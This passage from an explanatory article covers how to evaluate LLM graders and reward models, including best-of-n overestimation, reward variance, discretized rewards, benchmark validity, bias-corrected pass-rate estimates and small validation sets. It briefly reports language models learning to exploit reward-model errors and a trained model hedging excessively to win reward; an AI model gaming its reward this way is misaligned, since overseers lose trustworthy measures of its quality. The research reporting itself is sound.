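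| Judge | Overall correlation | Predicted recovery (within-prompt correlation) | Actual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 70% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 42% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 47% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 27% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 23% | 18.6% |

The formula was less accurate on other data. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87%. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, with two answers each, the correlation was 0.62 but recovery was only 50%. The formula is good enough for a rough plan, but a developer with labeled answers can measure recovery directly.

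#### Stronger selection and the grader's overestimates

An answer usually gets the highest score partly because it is good and partly because the grader overrates it. Suppose a grader's scores for answers to one prompt have the same mean and spread as the human labels, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.6. On average, the highest of four scores is 1.03 points above the mean, but the human label for that answer is 0.62 points above it, so the grader overrates the answer by 0.41 points. With 16 answers, the overestimate is 0.71 points.

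A calibrated grader's scores would have 60% of the spread of human scores, and its highest score would be right on average. It would choose the same answers as a grader with the full human spread, but a developer could trust the scores it gave them. Matching the human spread therefore makes the highest score too high on average, by an amount that grows with the number of answers.

In the normal model, the chosen answers still get better as n grows, but more slowly than their scores do. Real graders can do worse, because some rare answers get very high scores for bad reasons, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) let reward models choose among up to 32 answers to problems with checkable solutions. On programming problems, many of the models made worse choices once the number of answers passed a certain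 point.

A correlation can't predict where that point lies. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived an approximation for gentle selection that gradually gives more weight to high-scoring items:

gain ≈ A√d + Bd

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the mix of items. A is √2 times the correlation times the standard deviation of the human labels, so the first term has the same form as the best-of-n formula. B depends on how good the items with extreme scores are. Two graders with the same correlation can have different values of B, and then their gains diverge as selection gets stronger. The three researchers tested the formula only up to d = 0.1, which is weaker selection than choosing the better of two answers (d of about 0.19). They also mostly selected from items pooled across prompts instead of within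 each prompt.

### When a perfect ranking teaches slowly

A grader that ranks every answer correctly is as good as any grader can be for best-of-n selection, but it may not be for reinforcement learning, where the size of the differences between rewards also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards for the answers that the language model is likely to write to a given prompt.

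Razin and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. Training is slow when the variance is low because if likely answers all get nearly the same reward, changing their probabilities hardly changes the average. The gradient that training follows is then close to zero. They also prove that the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

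This argument doesn't depend on how the reward model ranks the answers. A reward model could rank all answers perfectly but give the likely ones rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, and the language model would improve very slowly in training. A second theorem, for a simplified kind of language model, shows that a reward model that ranks almost every pair in the wrong order can produce much faster improvement at first, if it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others.

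Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They first put all rewards on a common scale so that the variances were comparable. One of the reward models used for training was artificial and ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but with much smaller differences between their rewards.

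| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Pairwise accuracy on Pythia's answers | Pairwise accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Pythia's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Reward model trained half on each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking with small differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
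| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial reward model, which ranked answers perfectly but gave them only slightly different scores, led to significantly slower improvement than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a less accurate model worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores. After one pass, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the artificial one strongly influences them.

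Accuracy still mattered later in training. Improvement stopped sooner with an imperfect reward model, and quality could fall as the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in the rewards it assigned, but not in those assigned by ArmoRM, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models.

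The effect of uniformly small reward differences depends on the training method. The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so shrinking all of a prompt's rewards by the same factor leaves their advantages unchanged.

An overall match in spread doesn't settle any of this, because the spread could come almost entirely from differences between prompts.

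### False differences between equally good answers

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which can magnify small grading errors. If two answers are equally good and the grader scores them 4.00 and 4.01, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 1 and 5. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever caused the difference of 0.01.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that variance is useful only if it comes from real differences in quality. In one example, the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

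Accuracy can be split into two measures. Discriminative ability is the share of pairs with a real difference in which the better answer gets the higher reward. Specificity is the share of equally good pairs that get equal rewards. Both allow a margin for very small differences. Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99% on questions with several correct answers, but a specificity of only 42%. A benchmark in which one answer is always better would measure only discriminative ability.

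One remedy is to convert the rewards into a few levels. The method scores each answer four times, with small random parts of the reward model switched off, to estimate how uncertain the reward is. It then gives the same level to answers whose rewards are probably within a set distance of each other. For Skywork V1, this raised specificity to 52.5% and lowered discriminative ability slightly, to 97.4%. For another reward model, GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 78.5%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%.

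In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately trained a reward model to reward both correct answers and hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw rewards hedged excessively and followed instructions less well. One trained on levels hedged less and kept its performance.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with four existing reward models under various conditions. The levels improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers counted the other 14 as showing no clear difference. In one of those 14, the score on a mathematics test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three training runs broke down, and three runs are too few to rule out harm.

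These findings are compatible with Landesberg's complaint about ties. A tie is correct when two answers are equally good, but it loses information when one is better. Counting ties doesn't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator needs some pairs that people consider equally good.

### Benchmarks as predictors of training results

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt, covering chat, reasoning and safety. A reward model's score is based on how often it gives the preferred answer the higher reward. Because this method compares answers to the same prompt, it avoids the mistake of comparing score distributions. The score may not predict how good a language model will be after training with the reward model.

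Frick and colleagues tested this by having nine reward models choose preferred and rejected answers to the same 8,000 prompts, training a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices, and collecting 12,190 human votes on the resulting models' answers. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chatbots, measured by Spearman or Kendall correlation, had almost no relation to the votes. Chatbot rankings depend on average scores, in which errors on individual answers can cancel out.

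RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. All nine reward models were among the better ones on RewardBench, so this doesn't show that a model with a low score would have done as well in the votes. Nine models are also too few to compare so many possible predictors reliably, so the 0.77 correlation for the best predictor is probably somewhat too high.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. Its ties section has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it gets extra credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

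Scores on RewardBench 2 were closely related to results in best-of-n selection, and were a helpful but less reliable guide to results in reinforcement learning. Those results could be much worse if the reward model and the language model being trained came from different model families. Malik and colleagues therefore warn against simply choosing the top-ranked reward model.

Later studies mostly agree that accuracy alone predicts training results poorly:

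- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily produce better results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.
- *R-Align* (2026) gives correlations between 0.22 and 0.38 for LLM judges' accuracy on three benchmarks and the results of training with them. On one benchmark, a measure that also considers the judges' stated reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The judges' accuracy on that benchmark was between 73% and 76%, and such small differences could hardly have predicted much.
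- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a considerably closer relationship with both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning than other benchmarks have.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the weak relationship. Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some errors hardly affect training. Answers that score below the language model's current average generally don't become more likely, so it rarely matters which of two such answers ranks higher. Errors on answers the model almost never writes don't matter much either.

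Some grading errors even help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a more common mediocre answer had 0.8, and all others had −1. When trained on the true rewards, the model first learned to give the mediocre answer and kept giving it for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the model learned to give the best one directly.

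Shang and colleagues then designed a version of accuracy that ignores an error if all the worse answers score below the language model's average reward. They tried it with 13 reward models and four language models, again using ArmoRM in place of human judgement. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with it stayed below 0.4. They conclude that judging a reward model for training requires considering the language model and training method it will be used with.

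## Estimating averages when individual errors cancel

Many people use a grader only to estimate an average or a proportion, not to act on a single score or choose between two answers. A company may want to know what share of its chatbot's answers are acceptable, or a school district may want the average mark of all its pupils. If the grader passes 70% of the chatbot's answers and people would have passed 70% too, the company has the right number, no matter which answers the grader got wrong.

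The best argument for comparing score distributions is that a grader's individual errors can cancel, leaving its average accurate. This argument is sound for the answers in the comparison, but people have already scored those, so nobody needs a grader to find their average. A grader is useful for answers people haven't scored, and the distributions have to match on those answers too.

### Quantification and cancelling errors

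Machine-learning researchers use the term quantification for estimating class shares, such as the share of answers that pass. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, quotes Forman's 2008 definition of the task as finding the best estimate of the number of cases in each class without assuming that the labeled items are a random sample of the new ones. The simplest method is to classify every item and count the results, as an evaluator does when reporting a grader's pass rate. According to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the outline of a quantification competition, this method usually estimates the shares less accurately than is possible.

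It can still work surprisingly well with a poor classifier, because wrong passes raise the reported rate and wrong failures lower it:

reported pass rate = true pass rate + share wrongly passed − share wrongly failed

Suppose people would pass 500 of 1,000 answers. Grader G passes 70% of the good answers and fails 70% of the bad ones, so it wrongly fails 150 and wrongly passes 150. These errors cancel, and its overall pass rate is 50%, the same as people's. Grader H makes only 50 mistakes, but all of them are wrong passes, so its pass rate is 55%. G therefore gives a better estimate of the pass rate than H, even though it makes six times as many mistakes.

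### When the mix of answers changes

Now the developer improves the chatbot, and people would pass 800 of 1,000 answers. Grader G still judges 70% of good answers and 70% of bad ones correctly. But because there are more good answers and fewer bad ones, it wrongly fails 240 and wrongly passes 60, so it reports a pass rate of 62%. Grader H, which fails 90% of bad answers, wrongly passes 20 and reports 82%.

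| True pass rate | Grader G reports | Grader H reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 62% | 82% |
| 95% | 68% | 95.5% |

Grader G agrees with people on 70% of answers in every row. Only the balance between its two kinds of mistake changes. Its estimate never exceeds 70%, even for a perfect chatbot, and it rises by only 12 points when a chatbot improves from 50% to 80%.

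To write this generally, let a be the share of good answers that the grader passes, b the share of bad answers that it fails, and t the true pass rate. Then:

reported pass rate = a × t + (1 − b) × (1 − t)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show that a grader that makes mistakes estimates the pass rate correctly on average only when the true rate is (1 − b) / (2 − a − b). It overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones. When a = 90% and b = 70%, the rate it estimates correctly is 75%.

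They also simulated this grader on sets of 1,000 answers. The usual 95% confidence interval around the reported rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the grader's mistakes, so adding answers narrows it around the wrong number.

### Correcting with the two error rates

Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate, and gave a correction. For a grader, it has three steps:

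1. People label a set of answers that the grader has also scored. The evaluator computes a from the answers that people passed and b from those that they failed.
2. The grader scores all the new answers, which gives the reported pass rate.
3. The evaluator solves the formula above for the true pass rate:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For grader G and the improved chatbot, this gives (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.40 = 80%, which is correct. Quantification researchers call this method adjusted classify and count, as *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) describes. Using the formula requires human labels and grader verdicts for the same answers, because the two pass rates alone don't determine a and b.

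The labeled answers don't need to have the same pass rate as the new ones. An evaluator can estimate a and b on the old chatbot's answers and apply them to the new one, as long as the two rates stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the term "prior probability shift" for a change in only the class shares, and distinguishes it from changes in the items' features and in how features relate to classes. With a real chatbot, more than the pass rate may change. If the improved chatbot's remaining mistakes are subtler and grader G catches only half of them, G reports a pass rate of 66%, which the old correction raises to 90%.

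*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify using one set of labels for several models, report both rates for the judge, and treat a clear difference in the judge's quality between two models as a strong warning sign.

The correction also magnifies chance errors. For grader G, the last step divides by 0.40, so a chance error of one point in the reported rate becomes 2.5 points. Errors in estimating a and b grow in the same way. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (2021) stresses that efficient estimates of class shares need accurate classifiers.

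Lee and colleagues compare the corrected estimate with one that skips the grader and uses the human labels directly, as an ordinary sample of the new answers. If a and b are equal and the grader scores an unlimited number of answers, the corrected estimate is more precise only if both rates are above about 85%. Even at 90%, it is more precise only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%.

None of the seven LLM judges tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, the correction still reduced the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's win-rate estimates for all six chatbots in the test. The 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time or slightly more, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average,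 which is too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different repair estimates the grader's average error directly. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference, and it also works for numerical scores:

1. The grader scores a large number of unlabeled answers, and the evaluator takes the average.
2. People label a random sample of answers of the same kind, which the grader also scores.
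3. The evaluator subtracts the grader's score from the human label for each answer in the sample, and averages these differences.
4. The estimate is the average from step 1 plus the average difference from step 3.

For the improved chatbot, grader G's average is 62%. In the random sample, human labels average 18 points higher than G's, apart from sampling error, so the estimate is 80%. The method works even if a and b have changed.

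Prediction-powered inference requires labels for the new chatbot's answers. On the old chatbot's answers, where the pass rate was 50%, grader G's mistakes cancelled out, so its average error was zero. An evaluator who reused those labels would add zero to 62% and keep the wrong result, while the error-rate correction would turn 62% into 80%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in a simulation where they kept the new answers' true pass rate at 50% and the judge's error rates constant, but varied the labeled answers' pass rate from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two pass rates differed, but the error-rate correction was not.

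#### The variance of the estimate

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the variance as the sum of two parts. With N unlabeled answers and n labeled ones, it is:

variance = (variance of grader scores) / N + (variance of label minus score) / n

Grader scores are easy to produce, so N can be very large, and the first part then almost disappears. The second part stays the same no matter how many answers the grader scores. If the grader's scores have the same standard deviation σ as the human labels, the variance of the differences is 2σ²(1 − ρ), as in the earlier formula for mean squared error. Using the n human labels alone gives a variance of σ²/n. So when the standard deviations match, this basic method has a lower variance than the human labels alone only if the correlation is above 0.5, and at a correlation of zero it has twice the variance.

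*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the grader's scores by a number λ in both averages. If s and S are the standard deviations of the scores and the labels, and N is very large, the variance becomes:

variance = (S² + λ²s² − 2λρsS) / n

This is smallest when λ = ρS/s, which gives:

smallest variance = S²(1 − ρ²) / n

Scaling the grader's scores by this λ gives them a standard deviation of ρS, the same as a calibrated grader's. If someone has stretched the scores to match the human spread, the method shrinks them again. If the correlation is zero, λ is also zero, and the estimate uses only the human labels. In simulations with very noisy predictions, the tuned method did fall back to the human labels.

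In practice, evaluators have to estimate λ, and they often use the same labels to do it. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when they do, the usual estimate of the variance is always lower than the variance for human labels alone, even if the grader is useless. An evaluator with few labels could therefore report an improvement that doesn't exist.

The next table compares the methods when the true pass rate is 80%, people label 200 random answers, and the grader scores an unlimited number. The figures come from the variance formulas, with λ known exactly.

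| Method | 95% margin, grader right on 70% of good and bad answers | 95% margin, grader right on 95% of good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±15.9 points | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.2 points | ±3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±5.2 points | ±2.9 points |

Grader G (the middle column) hardly improves on 200 human labels with any method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which methods like prediction-powered inference have a smaller variance than error-rate corrections. The choice of method therefore depends largely on the labels. The tuned method is better with a fresh random sample, while the error-rate correction can use old labels if the error rates haven't changed.

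### How many human labels a grader can save

In the best case, with unlimited grader scores, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the original, so an evaluator needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human labels for the same precision.

| Correlation with human labels | Labels needed to match 1,000 human labels used alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

The formula doesn't include the grader's mean or spread. Grader B from the ten-answer example matches the human distribution exactly, but its correlation with the human grades is zero, so it saves no labels. Grader C, which reverses the human order, would save all of them if the evaluator allowed a negative λ.

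Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass/fail verdicts, no other unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and a random sample of labels can do better. They also prove that a judge with no average bias can agree with the labels at any rate from 50% to just under 100% and still not reduce the number of labels needed. For example, if people and a judge each pass 99% of answers but their verdicts are unrelated, they agree on just over 98%. The judge has the right pass rate, but an evaluator who doesn't already know that would need as many labels to confirm it as to measure the pass rate directly.

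Their main result applies when the model being judged is at least as good as the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model gets tasks right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 tasks right, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on ten of them. If five of those verdicts are wrong passes and five are wrong failures, the judge's pass rate is 90%, which is correct. But the judge has caught only five of the model's ten mistakes and has failed five correct answers. Its correlation with the truth is 0.44, so 1,000 labels combined with the judge give about as precise an estimate as 1,250 labels alone. If all ten wrong verdicts are wrong failures, the judge's pass rate is 80%, but its correlation is 0.67 and the 1,000 labels are worth 1,800. The second judge is more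 useful despite its wrong pass rate, because the evaluator can use the labels to measure its bias and remove it.

In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues computed the largest possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a chatbot test. With pass/fail verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the saving, but it stayed below two for the strongest models.

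The limit doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model it judges, which can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four. Developers may also be able to exceed the limit by training a specialized grader, if they have enough data, or by sampling different kinds of questions separately, although Dorner and colleagues found that separate sampling rarely raised the saving above a factor of two for leading models. Because the limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, improving judges doesn't remove it if the models they judge improve just as fast.

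### Ranking systems by their averages

Often an evaluator needs to know only which system is better, not its exact average. The reported difference between systems X and Y is:

reported difference = true difference + (grader's bias for X − grader's bias for Y)

A grader that is ten points too lenient with both systems still gives the right difference between their scores. Random errors also partly cancel in an average. If a grader's errors on single translations are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, they add only about 0.6 points of error to the average of 1,000 translations.

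Machine translation has the longest record of this effect. BLEU scores a translation by counting the words and phrases it shares with a human translation. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU correlated with human scores at above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments.

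*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic raters on 14 language pairs that had human reference translations. A rater scores higher on the system-level measure when it agrees with people about which of two systems is better, and with similar certainty. The segment-level measure is how often the rater orders two translations of the same text as people do, including ties.

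| Rater | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| chrF | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Rater that sees only the source text | 0.51 | 0.19 |

GPT-4.1 tied for first place at ranking translation systems but was in the eighteenth rank group at evaluating individual segments. ChrF, which counts short character sequences shared with the human translation, did better than both LLMs on segments. The system and segment measures have different scales, so the rankings are more informative than the raw scores. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that chrF and two other baseline metrics also beat trained metrics that had done well in recent years, and they have no full explanation. A company could reasonably use GPT-4.1 to choose a translation system but should hesitate to use it to find individual bad translations.

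Average metric scores can identify the better of two systems more reliably than a small human study. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, analysed 1,324 pairs of translation systems. They treat human scores as unbiased but noisy, and metric scores as biased but steady. BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words to compare a translation with a human one, chose the better system about as reliably as 600 human judgments per system. This result assumes an unlimited supply of translations for BERTScore and treats the human raters' average view as the truth.

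Wei and Jia calculate that human evaluation needs at least 10,000 judgments to detect a difference of one point out of 100 between systems, even if the annotators make no random errors. But their result for translation doesn't hold for every task. On a set of text summaries, BERTScore and human judgments ranked the two systems differently in 33% of pairs, compared with 10% for translation.

### Graders that favour one system

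Bias cancels in a comparison only if it is about the same for both systems. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) tested this with XCOMET, a learned metric. XCOMET's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with human scores for Chinese–English segments, which is high for this task. The human scores are penalties, with about one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

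An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 (roughly one major error) for the best of 15 systems and −10.2 (roughly two) for the worst. XCOMET ranked the worst system twelfth instead of fifteenth and the best system second instead of first. Pooling the segments from all systems would hide these differences, because errors in favour of some systems offset errors against others.

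In search evaluation, by contrast, evaluators rate whether documents are relevant to a query, then score each search system by how high it places the relevant ones. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), GPT-3.5's relevance labels had a kappa of only 0.26 with human labels, but both sets of labels put the same system first. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, 2024) reports that an LLM tool ranked 77 sets of search results from 19 teams much as people did, although people were stricter. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) describes earlier studies in which LLMs gave higher grades than people on average, but the system rankings typically had Kendall correlations above 0.85. Comparing label distributions would have counted against these graders for being lenient, even though their leniency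 had little effect on the system rankings.

But a high rank correlation is easier to get if some systems are obviously bad. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined the LLM tool's ranking of search systems. Leaving out the 15 weakest of 75 systems lowered the Kendall correlation from 0.89 to 0.84, so about 8% of pairs of the remaining systems were in the wrong order. One system scored 0.81 with the LLM's labels and 0.63 with human labels.

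In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found a case in which the ranking of systems failed almost completely. They compared 14 ways of ranking search results, seven of which used language models. Six others were artificial rankings built from the human relevance labels, one of them perfect and the rest with deliberate mistakes. On one set of queries, the perfect ranking scored 0.89 by human labels and the best LLM-based system scored 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the perfect ranking scored 0.86 and the same LLM-based system scored 0.95.

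Across all 14 systems, the Kendall correlation between the judge's ranking and the human ranking was 0.08 on that set and 0.14 on another. Yet the judge's kappa on single documents was 0.46 and 0.36, well above GPT-3.5's 0.26 in the earlier study. The judge agreed better with humans on single documents but ranked systems much worse, because its errors consistently favoured one type of system. The study's design may explain part of this reversal, because the artificial rankings use the same human labels that define the truth, so any mistakes in those labels count in their favour. Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge preferred text written by LLMs.

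A developer can also create such a bias by using a metric to build the system. Some translation systems generate several candidate translations and keep the one a metric scores highest, which favours whatever the metric overrates. The organizers of the 2025 WMT translation competition warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking might favour these systems, and said that a human ranking would replace it.

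A judge can rank two models in the wrong order even if it has no preference for any system's style. Dorner and colleagues prove this for a judge that answers the questions itself and marks a model right whenever their answers match. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right plus ten more, and model Y gets all 100 right. The judge matches model X on the 80 questions that both get right and on the ten that both get wrong, so it reports 90%, which is model X's true score. It matches model Y only on the 80, so it reports 80%. An evaluator who checked the judge's average only on model X would find no error, but would then rank model Y below model X.

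To prevent this, evaluators can label a random sample of each system's outputs and estimate the grader's bias separately for each system, which prediction-powered inference does automatically. Close comparisons still need many labels. Suppose two systems both pass about 80% of tasks and are scored by the grader that is right 95% of the time. With 200 labels per system, the margin of error for the difference between their pass rates is around ±4 points, which is too wide to tell which system is better if they differ by two points.

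## What a small validation set can show

The last example assumed 200 human labels per system. Many published checks of graders use fewer than 100 items, and some use a few dozen. With so few items, a poor grader can look good by chance. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common approach in which researchers compare an LLM's ratings with expert ratings on a convenience sample, typically without justifying its size.

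### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Evaluators often run a paired t-test to check whether a grader's mean score differs from the mean human label. They average the differences between score and label, then divide by the standard error, which is how much that average typically varies from sample to sample. If the result is beyond about ±2, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Like the medical researchers described earlier, they often read a result closer to zero as agreement.

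If scores and labels both have a standard deviation of σ, the differences have a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), as shown earlier. With n items, this gives:

standard error = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

The less a grader agrees with people, the larger the standard error and the harder it is to detect a bias. Suppose four graders are each too lenient by 0.25σ, and an evaluator tests each on 50 items.

| Correlation ρ | Standard error | Expected test statistic | Chance of "no significant difference" |
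|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06σ | 3.95 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.14σ | 1.77 | 59% |
| 0 | 0.20σ | 1.25 | 77% |
| −1 | 0.28σ | 0.88 | 86% |

All four graders have the same bias, but the test nearly always detects it in the best grader and usually misses it in the one that ranks items in the opposite order from humans. An evaluator who kept only the graders that passed the test would tend to keep the worst ones.

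The test is also easier to pass with fewer items. *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024) found a significant difference between instructors' grades and the grades students gave each other across all classes combined, but no significant difference between graders within any single class.

The usual paired test for pass/fail verdicts is McNemar's, which compares the number of wrong passes with the number of wrong failures. In the earlier example, grader E made 20 mistakes and grader F made four, but each made as many wrong passes as wrong failures, so the test finds no difference between either grader and people.

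Researchers make the same mistake when they compare systems. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) calls two question-answering systems comparable on 500 trivia questions because a three-point difference was not significant. If exactly one of the two systems was right on 20% of the questions, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +7 points. The paper has much better evidence for its LLM judge, which agreed with people on 95% of individual answers, with a kappa of 0.88.

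Significance tests on a judge's raw scores can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with humans. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that use LLM judges to compare conditions. For many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement between judge and human was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias can produce a significant result when random errors are small. In one demonstration, the hypothetical researchers combined several judges, used a held-out validation set and had two people score a random subset, but still got a highly significant result that was false. Arawjo recommends correcting the scores with prediction-powered inference.

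### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test requires evidence that two means are close. It has three steps:

1. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference in means that wouldn't matter.
2. The evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference.
3. The means count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on either side of zero.

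*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses this test to compare quality ratings for two models that adjust sound. The ratings differed by 0.115 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.069. The 90% interval is 0.115 ± 1.645 × 0.069, or 0.002 to 0.229. This is within the margin of 0.25, so the models pass. They would have failed with a margin of 0.20, so someone who sets the margin after seeing the data can determine the result.

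*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests ratings of 250 pairs of answers for both difference and equivalence. None of the eight average ratings differed significantly from the point that means "equally good". The paper notes that this isn't evidence of equivalence, but all eight also passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30 points, fixed in advance.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points out of 100 because this is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than annotators typically disagree by. It also gives results for margins of 5 and 7 points, so readers can apply their own standard.

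Better graders pass an equivalence test more easily. With 50 items, a margin of 0.25σ and no true bias, a grader with a correlation of 0.9 passes about 97% of the time. One with a correlation of zero almost never passes, because its confidence interval extends about 0.34σ on either side of the estimate, which is more than the margin.

More labels remove this protection. An unbiased grader whose scores have zero correlation with the human scores passes 90% of the time with about 350 items, and one that reverses the human order passes at the same rate with about 700. Passing would be the correct result for both, because the test checks only the mean and their means are correct.

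Evaluators can also apply the method to agreement on individual items. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces one human annotator at a time with an LLM and tests whether the average agreement among annotators stays within a margin based on how much people differ from each other. Showing that agreement stays within a margin usually takes more data than showing that an LLM is no worse than people. Omar and colleagues found that the equivalence version of their test needs substantially more items. That version also fails LLMs that raise agreement too much, so in simulations, LLMs better than the human annotators passed it only 3% of the time, compared with 98% for the ordinary test.

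### Tests of the whole distribution

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of grader scores with that of human scores. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score and the gap between the two shares. It then finds the largest gap across all scores.

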